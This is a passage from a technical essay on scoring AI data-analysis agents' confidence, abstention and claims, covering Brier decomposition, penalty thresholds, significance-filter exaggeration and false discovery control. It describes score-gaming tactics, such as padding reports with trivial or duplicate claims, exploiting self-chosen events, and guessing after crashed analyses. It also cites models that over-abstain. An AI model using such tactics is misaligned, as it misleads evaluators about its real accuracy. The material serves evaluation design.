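An agent needs both calibration and discrimination to get a good average score. Calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the datasets to which the agent gives a probability of 80% contain an effect. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to datasets with an effect than to datasets without one.

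The Brier score splits exactly into parts that measure them. Suppose an agent uses only a few distinct probabilities. Let $w_k$ be the share of datasets on which it states $P_k$, let $f_k$ be the fraction of those that contain an effect, and let $\bar f$ be the fraction overall. By the same algebra as in the proof of propriety, the average Brier score within group $k$ is $(P_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

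$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Allan Murphy (1973) introduced this split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of null datasets. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading, in which each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed when it was stated. Reliability is how much this improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected probabilities score than always stating the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008)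 extends the split to proper scores in general.

Four simple agents show how the parts work in the running example. Two of them use the most accurate cutoff, a difference of 0.15, and are right on 86% of datasets.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal analyst | 0 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.33 |
| Cutoff, states 86% or 14% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.41 |
| Cutoff, states 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 1.00 |
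| Always states 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can give that answer without opening the data file. In Liu's main experiment, where 240 of 350 datasets contained a real predictor, an agent could achieve the same calibration by always stating 69%.

The table also shows that the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Under the Brier score, the agent that states 99.9% easily beats the one that always states 50%, because it gets most of the datasets right. Under the log score it loses, because it is wrong on 14% of datasets and is penalized nearly 7 points for each error. Which ranking is appropriate depends on how the agent will be used. If we can recalibrate it first, its discrimination is valuable and its overconfidence is easy to repair, but if people will take its 99.9% literally, using no agent may be safer.

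The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dataset with an effect receives a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen null dataset, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the ideal analyst reaches 0.93 in the running example. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so halving every stated probability would not change an agent's AUROC.

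Real models' confidence scores can also separate right from wrong answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several ways of attaching a confidence to the same model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The event here is a correct answer, which occurred 63% of the time. The average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations had a calibration error of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The classifier also had the better Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.36, but stating 63% for every answer would have scored slightly better, at 0.23.

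Raw Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across tasks. If only one dataset in ten contains an effect, always stating 10% scores 0.09, which is better than the ideal analyst's score when each dataset has a 50% chance of containing one. Forecasters correct for this with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. The maker of a planted-effect task can avoid the problem by dividing the Brier score by a constant fixed in advance, such as 0.25 when the chance of an effect is 50%, because a proper score stays proper when rescaled.

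### What binned calibration error misses

Most work on language models reports expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the stated probabilities into bins, often ten, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result is easy to read, but it should not be the score an agent tries to optimise.

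Calibration error's main weakness is that it ignores discrimination. An agent that always states the base rate gets an error of zero in the long run. So does the cutoff agent that states 86% or 14%, even though it gives the same 86% to a difference of 0.16 as to one of 0.6. An agent with more information can at best match their score, by stating its confidence honestly.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose an agent states 81% on datasets where the true frequency is 89%, and equally often states 89% where it is 81%. The agent ranks the two groups backwards, but its stated confidence and the true frequency both average 85%, so a bin from 80% to 90% shows no error. Siegert explains that binning also affects the Brier decomposition, because the three terms generally no longer add up to the actual score when probabilities vary within a bin. He suggests computing the terms as differences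 between average scores instead, which also allows corrections that are smoother than binning, such as logistic regression.

With few datasets, the measured calibration error is mostly noise, because observed frequencies scatter around the true ones and taking absolute gaps turns this scatter into apparent miscalibration. In the running example with ten bins, the ideal analyst would show an average calibration error of about 0.08 on 100 datasets and about 0.03 on 1,000, although its true error is zero. An agent with an error of 0.08 on 100 datasets may therefore be perfectly calibrated. The same scatter affects the decomposition. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that computing it from a sample makes the score that recalibration could achieve look better than it is.

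A plot of observed frequency against stated probability still helps show whether an agent's probabilities are too high or too low. Brier published an early version as a table of 85 rain forecasts, in which rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. He added that close agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies would not be enough to show that forecasts are useful, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses the lowest and highest probability categories.

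### Naming the event

None of these scores means anything until the maker has said which event the probability refers to. "I am 90% confident" could refer to several, and their probabilities can be far apart. At an observed difference of 0.28, an agent with the ideal analyst's knowledge should give these:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The program planted an effect | 0.88 |
| The verdict "no effect" is correct | 0.12 |
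| Predicting from the two group averages beats ignoring the groups, on 100 new rows per group | 0.78 |
| The same fixed analysis, run again on the same file, gives the same verdict | 1.00 |
| A new sample, with the coin unchanged, is again significant in the same direction | 0.50 |

The most obviously damaging mistake is to confuse the probability that an effect exists with the probability that the agent's verdict is correct. When the two averages are identical, an agent should answer "no effect" with 90% confidence. If the scoring program treats this as a 90% probability of an effect, the expected Brier score is 0.73 instead of 0.09, so the program scores one of the best possible answers as one of the worst. The mistake is easy to miss because the two probabilities are equal whenever the verdict is "effect".

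Letting the agent choose its own event also creates a loophole. If the score covers only the probability that the agent's claim is correct, the agent can claim that the planted difference is exactly 0.7134, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. A simpler remedy in a planted-effect task is for the maker to set the event.

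Liu asked about the event "my model will predict well", which makes sense if the agent's product is a forecast. An agent can be 88% sure of an effect and 78% sure that using it will help, without contradicting itself. Scoring the 78% against the planted value would make a calibrated agent look underconfident.

Agreement between reruns is a poor substitute for correctness, although it can be measured without knowing the truth. Li and colleagues list consistency across repeated responses among the proxies that earlier methods used as training targets for confidence. But an agent that runs the same test on the same file every time will always get the same result, even on null datasets where noise produced a difference of 0.28. Agreement with a rerun on new data is a separate event, and its 50% probability mostly reflects the test's low power.

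So the prompt should ask for something like "the probability that the program that generated this dataset added a nonzero difference to group B". If "no effect" also covers differences too small to matter, the prompt should instead ask for the probability that the difference was larger than that cutoff. The event is also still well defined when the agent answers "cannot tell". An agent that abstains when the planted difference is 0.15 can still state 50%, and the maker can score that number like any other.

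## Abstention and the penalty for a wrong answer

An agent that states 50% at an observed difference of 0.15 has described its evidence well, but it still has to choose a verdict, and its best choice depends on how the maker scores verdicts. Under plain accuracy it should guess, because a guess earns half a point on average and "cannot tell" earns nothing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive is one reason language models make things up. They prove that abstaining never has the best expected score under accuracy scoring, because whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and developers choose between models partly by their scores on such benchmarks.

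*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

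### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and "cannot tell" earns 0. An agent whose verdict has probability $p$ of being right expects to earn $p - L(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, the maker sets that fraction equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

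A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for 0.75. With a penalty of only 1, o4-mini averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 on the SimpleQA answers above, so their ranking reverses.

The maker can also give credit for abstaining: 1 point for a correct verdict, $t$ for "cannot tell" and 0 for a wrong verdict. This is the first score multiplied by $1-t$, plus $t$, so the best policy is the same. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, the agent should answer when it is more than 75% sure. They also propose stating the rule in the prompt, as some human exams do, and call this an open rubric.

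In their main experiment, they asked a model each question twice and made it abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would discard the method.

The penalty also makes the planted value a fairer answer key. When noise hides a planted effect, "no effect" still counts as wrong, but an agent can now abstain when an answer is too likely to be wrong. Its best policy is to decide using the probability an ideal analyst would assign, and the task maker can score the agent without computing that probability.

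### Chow's rule

The idea is much older than language models. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it, typically so that a person or a slower program can handle it, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule is to reject an input when its most likely class has a probability below a threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recounts that this rule minimizes the expected penalty if errors and rejections each have a fixed penalty. The rule also rejects the fewest inputs of any rule with the same error rate.

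Chow adds that the error rate can be calculated from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold. When the threshold rises slightly above $t$, the system rejects a few more inputs. It had a probability $t$ of classifying each of these correctly, so a fraction $1-t$ of them would have been errors. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any answers. This would be very useful on real data, where nobody knows the truth, but it only works if the probabilities are accurate.

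*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. For example, an agent that reads a p-value of 0.048 as 95% certainty is overconfident when it says "effect" but not necessarily when it says "no effect". Requiring a higher stated confidence only for "effect" answers would correct this.

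### The regions for three verdicts

In a planted-effect task, the two classes are "effect" and "no effect". If $p$ is now the probability of an effect, the verdict "effect" is right with probability $p$ and "no effect" with probability $1-p$. With the same penalty for both errors, the best policy is to say "effect" when $p$ is above $t$, "no effect" when $p$ is below $1-t$, and "cannot tell" otherwise. In the running example the two cutoffs are

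$$d = 0.15 \pm \frac{\ln L}{15}$$

| Threshold (penalty) | "No effect" below | "Effect" above | Share "cannot tell" | Errors among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0% | 14.4% |
| 0.75 (3) | 0.077 | 0.223 | 24% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 (9) | 0.004 | 0.296 | 47% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 (19) | −0.046 | 0.346 | 62% | 1.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5 or lower, the agent should never abstain, because one of the two verdicts is always at least 50% likely to be right.

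These regions differ from those given by the usual significance test. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent should report an effect when the difference is 0.23, even though the p-value is 0.10. At a threshold of 0.9, it should say "cannot tell" when the difference is 0.28, which is significant, because the probability of an effect is only 88%.

In the last column, the ideal analyst with a threshold of 0.75 is wrong on 7.5% of its verdicts, not 25%. The threshold is the minimum confidence it needs to give a verdict, and it is much more confident than that in most of its verdicts. An agent that gets 92% of its verdicts right at this threshold is therefore not necessarily abstaining too much.

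The cutoffs also depend on the share of null datasets. If the program plants an effect in only one dataset out of ten, both cutoffs for a threshold of 0.75 rise by 0.146, so the agent should say "no effect" below 0.223 and "effect" only above 0.370. For a difference of 0.28, the best verdict changes from "effect" to "cannot tell", and for 0.15, from "cannot tell" to "no effect". The maker should therefore announce the share of null datasets along with the penalty.

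### Error against share answered

Each threshold gives an error rate among the verdicts given and a share of datasets answered. Plotting the first against the second for a range of thresholds produces a risk–coverage curve. The ideal analyst's error rate is 14.4% when it answers every dataset, 7.5% when it answers 76% of them, and 3.4% when it answers 53%.

The curve is steeper when the agent's confidence better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. An agent that uses the most accurate cutoff, 0.15, but states 86% confidence in every verdict can only answer everything or nothing. If it abstained on datasets chosen at random, it would still be wrong on 14% of the rest, so its curve would be flat.

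The curve also lets us compare a cautious agent fairly with a bold one, by reading both error rates at the same share answered. In small experiments, however, the curve is unreliable where the share answered is low. With 100 datasets and a threshold of 0.95, the ideal analyst gives about 38 verdicts and expects fewer than one error, so a single unlucky dataset can more than double its apparent error rate.

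### Asking for a verdict or a probability

Adding up the penalty score over all thresholds leads to the Brier score, just as averaging a reader's costs did. Multiplied by $1-t$, the penalty score gives a claim $c-t$ points, where $c$ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't. An agent that states probability $p$ should make the claim at every threshold below $p$, so its total over all thresholds is

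$$\int_0^p (c-t)\,dt = pc - \frac{p^2}{2} = \frac{c}{2} - \frac{(p-c)^2}{2}$$

The last term is half the Brier score. If the maker fixes the claim, for example "this dataset contains a planted effect", the agent can't influence $c$, so the total ranks stated probabilities exactly as the Brier score does. Wu and colleagues use twice this total as a training reward.

A verdict score tests an agent's probability under only one penalty for a wrong answer. Asking for the probability itself is a better way to measure confidence, because it gives more information per dataset and lets readers with different penalties apply their own thresholds afterwards.

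A verdict is necessary when the agent must decide something itself, such as whether a finding goes into a report that nobody will check. It also shows whether the agent acts on the confidence it states. If the maker asks for both a verdict and a probability, a program can derive the verdict that the probability implies and score it against the agent's actual verdict. When the derived verdicts score better, the agent's stated confidence was more useful than its decisions.

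### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Language models often answer when they should abstain, even when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in early 2026. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but still too rarely, and each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same failure, particularly on two sets of very hard questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help.

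Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, finds a more basic failure in small open models, whose abstention rate hardly responds to the stated threshold. The study tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, which rose to 91% when the prompt included a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point with that line, and made the models abstain slightly less without it. An evaluator who saw only the rise to 91% could therefore easily mistake it for caution.

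The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence doesn't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 abstained more when the instructed threshold was higher and when its own confidence was lower. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%. Moon and Kalai et al. tested factual questions, so it is still unclear how well an agent follows a threshold after analysing a dataset.

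The maker of a planted-effect task can check this by giving an agent the same datasets at two thresholds. At the higher threshold, the agent should answer "cannot tell" more often and, apart from random variation between runs, should not give a verdict on any dataset where it answered "cannot tell" at the lower one. For one of Moon's models, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the decisions on up to 40% of questions.

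An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took the probability each model gave to its own answer being correct, recalibrated it, and let a program decide when to abstain. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The program clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon recalibrated on the test questions, but did worse than that prompt at 0.75 when Moon recalibrated on a different set of questions. For planted-effect tasks, this is a reason to recalibrate on datasets with the same range of effect sizes and share of null datasets as the test.

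Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an agent that is careful when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when it isn't told. Running some datasets without stating the penalty would measure the difference.

### Always abstaining, and readers who need answers

An agent that always says "cannot tell" scores zero without opening the data file, and many agents that try score less. The reason follows from the definition of the score:

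$$\text{average score} = \frac{\text{share answered} \times (\text{accuracy on those} - t)}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 of Moon's models scored below zero, between −1.08 and −0.23. Even a good analyst can score below zero. In the running example, the most accurate rule that always gives a verdict is right on 86% of datasets but averages −0.44 at a threshold of 0.9.

A reader who loses nine times as much from a false claim as they gain from a true one is better off with the silent agent, so this ranking is correct for them. But it is a poor measure of skill. Some of Moon's models declined about half the questions or more and others only about 5%, yet all scored below zero. When forced to answer, they were right on only 35–61% of questions, so a negative score could reflect ignorance, bad decisions about when to answer, or both.

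Reporting the share answered and the accuracy of forced verdicts beside the score helps separate these causes. The maker can also include a low threshold. With a penalty of 1, any agent that is right more than half the time scores higher by answering than by abstaining.

Another objection is that readers need answers, and an agent that says "cannot tell" on 47% of datasets is not much help to someone who has to decide what to do next. This is really an argument about the threshold. If an abstention costs the reader $a$ points, answering pays whenever

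$$p > \frac{L-a}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and a deduction of 1 for abstaining, the confidence threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the agent in the running example should always give a verdict. A maker who thinks abstentions are undesirable can deduct points for them, which is better than returning to plain accuracy, where guesses are rewarded at any level of confidence.

An agent that abstains can also recommend what to do next. Doubling the sample to 200 rows per group would cut the share of "cannot tell" answers at a threshold of 0.75 from 24% to about 10%. An agent that abstains, states 50% and recommends 100 more rows per group is more useful to the reader than one that guesses "no effect".

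### Hypotheses the data cannot verify

*BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025) tests whether agents notice when a dataset lacks the variables a question is about, a problem that more rows can't fix. The benchmark contains 1,029 hypotheses from more than 300 published biomedical studies, mostly on cancer, along with the studies' data. An agent writes and runs analysis code, then labels each hypothesis true, false or non-verifiable. A hypothesis is non-verifiable if the dataset has no relevant variables or tables. One example is a claim that brain metastases of prostate cancer carry more mutations than other metastases, paired with a dataset that doesn't record the number of mutations.

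To test abstention, Wang and colleagues paired 100 hypotheses with datasets from unrelated studies, so the correct answer was always "non-verifiable". Agents that wrote their code in a single attempt gave that answer for 57% of the hypotheses with o3-mini and 63% with GPT-4o. An agent that planned its analysis and revised it after seeing results did so for 92%. OpenAI released both models in 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

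The single-attempt agents also gave verdicts after their code had crashed. They usually answered "non-verifiable", but in about 13% of these cases they called the hypothesis true or false with no analysis to support it. An agent that answers "non-verifiable" after a crash gets full credit if the hypothesis really is non-verifiable, so crashes need a separate status.

Abstention is probably easiest when a variable is missing, since an agent can often tell by reading the column names. In the two-group example, every column is present, and the agent has to judge that a difference of 0.15 is too ambiguous. Success on Wang and colleagues' 100 hypotheses therefore doesn't show that an agent will abstain when the evidence is weak.

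The benchmark's separate error rates also do not penalize an agent for abstaining too much. Wang and colleagues count a false positive when an agent calls a false hypothesis true, and a false negative when it calls a true one false. Their agents had false positive rates of 5–16% and false negative rates of 9–19%, depending on the agent and the type of study. An agent that labeled everything non-verifiable would make neither error and would correctly label all 100 unanswerable hypotheses.

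The threshold penalty discourages both guessing and abstaining on everything. The maker can plant an effect in half the datasets, then delete the column that identifies the groups in some of the datasets, keeping the planted values as the answer key. With a penalty of 3, an agent that guesses on the damaged datasets loses an average of one point on each. An agent that abstains on everything scores zero and misses the points it could have earned on the intact datasets.

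## Kinds of false finding and what each should cost

The threshold penalty deducts the same $L$ points for every wrong claim. But the claim "group B scores higher" could be wrong because the groups don't differ, because group B scores lower, or because another column accounts for the difference. Readers would care more about avoiding some of these errors than others.

### Five ways to be wrong

The maker can write a program that invites each kind of error:

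| Error | What the program does | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | Draws the outcome without using any other column | "B scores higher than A" |
| Wrong sign | Adds 0.1 to group B | "B scores lower than A" |
| Wrong variable | Computes the outcome from $x_1$ and makes $x_2$ a noisy copy of $x_1$ | "The outcome depends on $x_2$" |
| Exaggerated size | Adds 0.1 to group B | "B scores 0.4 higher than A" |
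| Association read as cause | Adds a hidden $z$ to both $x$ and the outcome | "Raising $x$ raises the outcome" |

A wrong sign can come from noise, in which case more rows will correct it, or from careless reading. If the file codes the treated group as 0 and the agent assumes that 1 means treated, more rows only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

An agent can easily pick the wrong variable when columns are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ explains 2% of the variance in the outcome, $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and the dataset has 200 rows. In about a third of such datasets, $x_2$ correlates with the outcome more strongly than $x_1$ does, so an agent that reports the strongest correlation will often name $x_2$. With enough rows, a regression on both columns would reveal the mistake.

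No analysis of the file can reveal the hidden $z$. The association between $x$ and the outcome is real and would reappear in new data, so "$x$ predicts the outcome" is correct, but "$x$ raises the outcome" is false. The vitamin D analyses by Fa and Culjak have this problem. If people with more vitamin D do have fewer symptoms of depression, the reason may be that they are healthier and spend more time outdoors. A task maker who wants to score causal claims therefore has to tell the agent whether the question is about prediction or causation.

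Exaggerating an effect's size differs from the other errors because the agent has found a real effect. The agent should get credit for the finding and a separate score for the size.

### Why significant estimates are too large

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows how to calculate two of these errors, using concepts Gelman developed with Francis Tuerlinckx in 2000. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

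In the running example, when the program adds 0.3 to group B, the observed differences scatter evenly around 0.3. The usual 5% test passes only those above about 0.28. This removes the lowest 44% of the estimates, and the rest average 0.40, a third too large. With 20 rows per group, the cutoff is 0.62, so every significant estimate is at least twice the planted effect.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the ratio always falls as power rises. Their proof contains a formula for it. If $\theta$ is the true effect in standard errors, $c$ is the cutoff (1.96 for the usual test), and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, then

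$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = 1 + \frac{\phi(c-\theta)+\phi(c+\theta)-2\theta\,(1-\Phi(c+\theta))}{\theta\,(2-\Phi(c-\theta)-\Phi(c+\theta))}$$

For the two-group dataset this gives:

| Planted effect | Rows per group | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 56% | under 0.01% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 16% | 1.2% | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 11% | 3.5% | 3.4 |
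| 0.02 | 100 | 5% | 34% | 17 |

Exaggeration is noticeable even at moderate power, while sign errors only become common when the test has almost no power. Gelman and Carlin give a real example of a test this weak. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

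Not all statisticians like these concepts. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and co-authors, argues that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect and to correct their estimates for selection. Gelman replies in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, printed with Lakens (2025), that he rarely needs the two error rates in his own work because he rarely selects results by significance, and that their main use has been to show what such selection does. An agent that tries several analyses and reports the significant ones is selecting results by significance.

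*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) points out that the exaggeration ratio is unknown in practice because nobody knows the true effect. In a planted-effect task, the maker can calculate the ratio by dividing each claimed size by the planted one.

An agent can avoid exaggerating by shrinking its estimates towards zero. Suppose the maker draws the planted differences from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation 0.14, the same as the noise in $d$. The best estimate is then half the observed difference, so an agent that observes 0.40 should report 0.20. Van Zwet and Cator show that such shrinkage removes the bias that selection creates. Scoring the claimed size by its squared distance from the planted size rewards this shrinkage, provided the maker has told the agent how the effects are distributed.

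### Who sets the costs

The penalty $L$ can represent how bad a false discovery is relative to a missed one. *Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression* uses the same ratio to set the threshold in studies that test thousands of genes.

With a separate penalty $L_k$ for each kind of error, a claim that is right with probability $p$ and wrong in way $k$ with probability $p_k$ has an expected score of

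$$p - \sum_k L_k\,p_k$$

The penalties depend on what the reader will do with the claim. Here are plausible values for three readers, in points lost per error when a correct claim earns one point:

| Error | Regulator | Exploratory scientist | Trading desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong sign | 19 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wrong variable | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Association read as cause | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |

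Approving a useless drug exposes every patient to its side effects, and approving one that makes the disease worse does even more damage. But rejecting or delaying an effective drug also harms patients. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews models of clinical trials that assign a loss to both errors for each patient in the target population. One model adds a loss for delay, because a larger trial makes all patients wait longer for a drug that may work. The right penalty for a false finding is therefore probably much lower than 9 when the disease is rapidly fatal and has no treatment.

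For an exploratory scientist, a false lead wastes one follow-up experiment, while a missed effect may never be found. A wrong sign hardly matters, since the follow-up would correct it. Even particle physicists, who conventionally require five standard errors to claim a discovery, have reason to vary that threshold. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls a single threshold for all cases "without foundation", because it should depend on prior belief and the consequences of both kinds of error.

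Traders don't care why a predictor works. A close proxy for the true predictor earns them nearly as much while the correlation lasts, but a wrong sign turns each expected gain into an expected loss.

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being right, a 10% chance of reporting an effect where there is none, a 5% chance of having the wrong sign, a 5% chance of naming the wrong variable and a 10% chance of mistaking an association for a cause. Its expected score is −2.5 for the regulator, about 0.6 for the scientist and 0.4 for the desk, so the agent should abstain for the regulator and report the claim to the other two. The maker therefore has to put the penalties in the prompt, and should publish the number of errors of each kind so that readers who would set different penalties can recompute the score.

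Errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Liu calculated the results for a forecaster who uses an agent's model when the agent predicts success and the historical average otherwise. On the datasets with the strongest signal, this reduced squared forecast error by 0.16–0.17% on average with three commercial agents. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, it increased the error by 5.74%. Qwen's false-positive rate was close to that of one of the commercial agents, so counting false positives would have missed most of the harm.

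Misses also differ in severity. *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing* (2014) accepts a fixed penalty for false discoveries but argues that the penalty for a miss should grow with the size of the missed effect. In a planted-effect task, this means giving more credit for recovering effects that would matter more to the reader.

### Reports with many findings

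Agents often receive an open-ended request, such as "find what affects the outcome", and return a list of findings. If a dataset has 18 columns unrelated to the outcome and the agent tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{18}$, or about 60%, assuming the tests are independent.

A maker can score such a list claim by claim. *Optimality in multiple comparison procedures* (2013) proposes awarding one point for each true discovery and subtracting $\lambda$ points for each false one, where the user sets $\lambda$. This applies the threshold penalty to each claim separately, so adding one claim doesn't change whether the agent should include another.

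Another option is to fail the whole report if it contains any false claim. This suits a document that one error would discredit, but it penalizes long reports. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true. An agent that suspects one of its claims is false also has no reason to leave out other doubtful claims, since further errors can't lower the score of a report that has already failed.

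A third option is to score the share of claims that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate, and count the share as zero when a report makes no claims. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model systems that look for patterns in the behavior of other models, and found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half of the queries to propose patterns and half to test them with new data. A data-analysis agent could do something similar by using some rows to propose findings and the rest to test them.

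Their filter gives each hypothesis an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% among $K$ hypotheses, it accepts the $k$ strongest only if each has an e-value of at least $K/(0.1k)$. The filter brought the rate down to about 10%, but it also cut true discoveries by 36% on average.

### Padding

With 18 hypotheses, that filter requires an e-value of 180 for a single claim. If the agent adds nine hypotheses that are certain to pass, such as "age in months rises with age in years", the doubtful claim needs only 27. This weakness is well known. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a 2001 paper by Finner and Roters on "cheating with FDR". The 2001 paper shows that by adding one null hypothesis sure to be rejected, an experimenter can test the interesting one at twice the intended error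 level.

Padding also defeats a simple per-claim score. Suppose a dataset has six planted effects and 18 unrelated columns, and $\lambda$ is 3:

| Report | Points if all true claims count | Any false claim? | Share false | Points if only planted effects count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | No | 0% | 0 |
| 2 planted effects | 2 | No | 0% | 2 |
| 5 planted effects, 2 false claims | −1 | Yes | 29% | −1 |
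| 2 planted effects, 2 false claims | −4 | Yes | 50% | −4 |
| The same, plus 16 trivial truths | 12 | Yes | 10% | −4 |

The padded report gets the most points when every true claim counts, although the reader learns nothing more from it than from the report above it. Padding also improves the average Brier score. If the agent gave its four serious claims 90% confidence each, their average is 0.41. Adding 16 trivial claims at 99% lowers the average to 0.08, which is better than the ideal analyst's 0.10 in the running example.

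The same trick can raise scores for factual accuracy in generated text. *Core* (2024) finds that models can increase their share of supported facts by making vague or trivially true statements, or by repeating the fact most likely to be true, and proposes counting only informative, unique claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) weights claims by importance, and describes an earlier system, SAFE, that also gives credit for completeness. SAFE's score relies on an assumed number of supported facts in a complete answer. The maker of a planted-effect task has the full list of planted effects, and can give credit once for each effect, no credit for other true statements, and a penalty for false ones. Trivial claims then add nothing to the score, as the last column of the table shows.

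A score that credits recovered effects must also penalize false claims. InsightBench had no such penalty, so agents could add invented insights without lowering their scores. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixed this by also matching each reported insight to its closest reference insight and averaging the match scores, a measure called precision. But several reported insights can match the same reference. An agent with one true and two false claims has a precision of about 33%, and stating the true one ten times raises it to 83%. Zhu and colleagues found that high-scoring reports contained many duplicates. Allowing each planted effect to match only one claim would stop duplicates from raising the score.

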